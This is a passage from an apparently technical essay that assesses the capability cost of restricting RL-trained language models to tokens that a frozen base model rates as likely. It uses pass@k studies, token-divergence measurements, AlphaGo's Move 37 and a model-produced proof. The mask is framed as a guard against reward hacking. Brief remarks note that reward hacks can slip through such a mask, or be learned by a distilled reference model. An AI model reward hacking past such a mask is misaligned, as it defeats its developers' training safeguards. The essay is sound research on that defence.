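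Returnability is easier to transfer. An agent can restore a file from a backup but cannot unsend an email. Designers could let an agent try unfamiliar commands where a backup covers everything those commands can change, and keep the mask strict elsewhere. This would allow some exploration without a smoothness assumption.

A learner can also ask for help, as the pessimistic imitator does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, no learner can tell which is which. The paper's agent asks a mentor in unfamiliar states and reuses the answers in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions both grow more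 slowly than time, so the average of each per time step falls towards zero.

This proof also needs a measure of similarity between states, and its guarantee weakens quickly as $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, increases. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the shortfall grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is about 32,000 in one dimension and about 993,000 in a thousand dimensions, where it guarantees almost nothing.

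## How much capability lies within the base model's support

The cautious robot in the corridor missed 89% of the reward because its reachable safe set ended before the best position. A mask could make a language model miss that much reward or almost none, depending on how many useful skills need tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. Most of the evidence comes from a related debate about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at tasks its base model already completed occasionally.

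### Pass@k as a probe of support

Researchers in this debate mostly use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct. If a model answers correctly with probability $s$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-s)^k$$

With 1,024 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a question that it gets right 1% of the time. Its chance falls to 64% if it gets the question right 0.1% of the time, and to 10% at 0.01%. Pass@k therefore works like a test of whether the correct answers to a question lie within the model's effective support, with a threshold of roughly $1/k$ on their total probability.

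*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made correct answers easier to sample but did not add new ones. Consistent with this, a smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model solved after reinforcement learning but that its base model got wrong when it always chose its likeliest token. The base model solved all 29 within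 64 samples.

Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, so the sampler masked the tail of the distribution. Every correct answer that a base model produced is therefore one that this mask allows.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the same settings on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.3% of them on one attempt and 61.6% within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19.8% on one attempt. The mask therefore allowed about three times the accuracy that training achieved, if we count every correct answer as a real solution.

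### Solutions kept, lost and found

Wu and colleagues looked at which questions a model gains and loses, since a total can hide both. They sampled each model many times and sorted the questions into four groups:

- Preserved ($P$): both the starting model and the trained model solve it at least once.
- Lost ($S$): only the starting model does.
- New ($E$): only the trained model does.
- Out of support: neither does.

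The retention rate is $P/(P+S)$, the share of the starting model's successes that survive training. The discovery rate is $E/(P+E)$, the share of the trained model's successes that are new. For most models, Wu and colleagues drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per maths question and between 1,024 and 16,384 on other tasks. For OLMo-2-1B they drew 256.

| Trained model | Preserved | New | Lost | Retention | Discovery |
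|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| OLMo-2-1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

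Only the new questions matter for a mask, because the starting model could already solve the lost ones. New questions are rare. Even on tasks outside maths, where discovery was higher, it reached only 0.04 for the first six models. OLMo's higher figure may be partly due to its smaller sampling budget. A starting model that gets a question right 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, but almost no chance of failing 8,192 times in a row.

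Some of the new successes look real. The first version of ProRL kept its lead over the starting model on one-dimensional grid puzzles, a box-moving task and the colouring of 20-vertex graphs, up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another graph-colouring task, training improved only reliability. The trained model solved 96% of the problems on one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

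### Lucky answers

The standard objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniform random guesses would include the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that the starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, against 83.3% for ProRL. Real guesses are not uniform, but I would still treat that gap as weak evidence.

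Guessing probably helps the base model more than the trained model, because the base model's answers vary more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts per AIME problem, and the trained model gave 8.0.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning to check whether it had reached correct answers by luck. Of the 25 school maths problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. On the hardest AIME problems, five of the six clear cases had one. The base model also overtook the fine-tuned model on code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Luck inflates the results at very large sampling budgets, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

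### Evidence that training adds something

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues tried to get past the starting model's limits by training for much longer. They began with a small model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's output, and they periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but reached a plateau on others.

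ProRL shares four authors, including its first, with the study by Wu and colleagues, which found that ProRL lost several times as many questions as it gained. The gains are still evidence that long training can reach new solutions. But they came from a run with a moving reference, so we can't infer from them what a frozen mask would have allowed.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. After RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer), a model often stays so close to its base model that a linear approximation around the base describes it well. On unfamiliar tasks, longer training gradually moves the model too far from the base for this approximation to hold, and the model can then learn something new.

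A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When updates were restricted to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

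Agents that use tools might gain more, because one search result can determine what to search for next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with 100 questions that each required two searches in sequence. Within 64 attempts, the trained agent solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but the numbers are small. On 100 maths problems not used in training, the trained agent gained three and lost three, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. A question that the starting model gets right 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in all 64 attempts.

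Better evidence comes from studies of whether models learn to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and build trees with shapes they had not practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the second needed the first one's answer. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

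Reinforcement learning does not reliably teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended two-part chains to longer ones, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples in supervised training. Without those examples, the model gained nothing, even though it had each separate skill. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding that models can learn to compose from separate skills alone. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on single skills and unreliable gains on combinations. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

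### Why whole solutions don't settle the cost of a mask

A token mask can allow a solution that the reference model almost never samples. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, and the reference model makes each one correctly with probability 0.1. It will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare for pass@k to detect at any practical $k$. But a mask with a threshold of 0.05 allows all ten decisions, so a policy that learns them from easier problems, or from partial credit, can write the whole solution every time. Most new combinations of familiar steps should be allowed in the same way, so the studies of composition mildly support the second premise.

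A correct answer may depend on one word that the base model gives a probability of 0.001. The model will probably find that answer within a few thousand unrestricted samples, so it counts as solvable under pass@k, but a threshold of 0.01 blocks it.

These studies also trained without a base-model mask. A mask changes which attempts the policy can learn from, so it could prevent a skill from developing even if the finished skill uses only allowed tokens.

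### How often trained models choose unlikely tokens

*Sparse but Critical* comes closer to measuring how much capability the restriction would remove. It takes answers written by two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compares each version's probabilities with the base model's at every token. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative method, and the other with DAPO, which drops the KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. In the table, a "changed" position is one where the trained and base models' distributions differ substantially.

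| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no difference | over 98% | over 83% |
| Changed positions where the trained model's top token was in the base model's top three | over 90% | over 80% |
| Changed positions where that token had a base probability below 0.01 | almost none | about 5% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (base model: 8%) | 26% | 45% |

A mask with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore have changed almost none of SimpleRL's top choices, but it would have interfered more with DAPO, the stronger model.

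The researchers then let the base model write the answers and swapped in the trained model's tokens where the two differed most. About 38 effective swaps per answer were enough to match SimpleRL, and about 280 were enough to match DAPO. If 5% of those 280 tokens had a base probability below 0.01, a mask would block about 14 per answer. If every swap mattered equally, that would remove about a twentieth of the gain. But the researchers suggest that the rare tokens may matter more. In the reverse test, swapping about 173 base-model tokens into each answer was enough to bring DAPO back down to 8%.

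*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four pairs of smaller models. Training changed the top token at 1% to 4% of positions, and the new choice was on average about second in the base model's ranking. The paper says the new choice was always in the base model's top five, but its measurements show that it was outside the top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The upper figure is about 20 tokens in a 16,000-token answer. The paper measured this on answers that the base model wrote, which may understate how far a trained model strays in its own answers.

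Akgül and colleagues also showed that much of the gain is available without reinforcement learning. They trained only on the base model's own answers to 50 maths problems, at points where the model was uncertain, favouring choices that led to correct answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, from 30% to 50%, the same as SimpleRL.

A mask might still block something useful and harmless. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. If the base model gives "Alright" a probability below 0.01 at the start of an answer, a mask would block it. The policy might learn another opening that works as well, but nobody has tested this.

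All these measurements come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on maths. Much longer training, or training on long agentic tasks, could depend more on tokens to which the base model assigns low probability.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a useful but improbable action comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which it won, surprised the commentators, and some took it for a mistake. Using a network trained on human games, DeepMind estimated the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000.

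A mask applied to whole moves would have excluded this move. With at most 362 options (361 points and a pass), a move with a probability of 0.0001 fails an absolute threshold of 0.01, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05, whatever the probabilities of the other moves. AlphaGo could play it because its search used the network's probabilities only as a guide and could override them after looking ahead. AlphaGo might have won with another move, but the mask would have removed the one its search rated best.

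A token mask might have allowed the same move. Suppose a language model writes the move as a letter and then a number, each with a probability of 0.01. The move still has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but both tokens pass a threshold of 0.005. This helps a token mask preserve capability, but it also weakens the protection, because a reward hack can get through in the same way.

### A new proof

Mathematics now has harder cases than Go. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The paper lowers the exponent in the running time for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. In a note on the write-up (October 2026), Vassilevska Williams writes that an internal Anthropic model produced the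 proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

The proof may not have needed improbable tokens, even though no base model could have copied it from its training text. Like any long text, a proof can be astronomically improbable as a whole even if every token's probability is above the threshold. Mathematicians write new proofs mostly in existing vocabulary, and a newly defined term becomes likely once it has appeared. It seems plausible that most of the novelty was in how the proof combined likely tokens.

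A few tokens could still have been improbable and essential, perhaps where the model first tried an unusual construction. These tokens may not appear in the published proof, which may leave out many steps of the model's search.

### Measuring and reducing the cost

A laboratory with the original transcripts and the base model could check this directly. It would score every token of the trained model's reasoning under the base model and find those below the threshold. At each one, it would substitute an allowed token, let the trained model continue, and have a proof checker judge the result. If the model still reached a proof, the blocked token was only one way to express the idea.

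For ordinary skills, researchers could make a first estimate without further training by taking an existing trained model, applying a mask from its base model at several thresholds, and counting how many problems it still solves. A small drop would mean that the trained model's skill fits within the mask, but a large drop would be harder to interpret, because a model trained under the mask might have learned to reach the same answers in allowed words.

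Only comparing training runs with and without the mask can show whether a policy would discover the skill. Researchers should group the results by how often the base model succeeds, because a mask that doesn't hurt performance on problems the base model solves one time in ten could still prevent progress on problems it has never solved.

If the mask turns out to remove a lot of capability, developers could improve the reference model before freezing it. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. A reference model trained this way would rate more of the stronger model's useful steps as likely. It would also learn any reward hacks in those answers, and the mask would then allow them.
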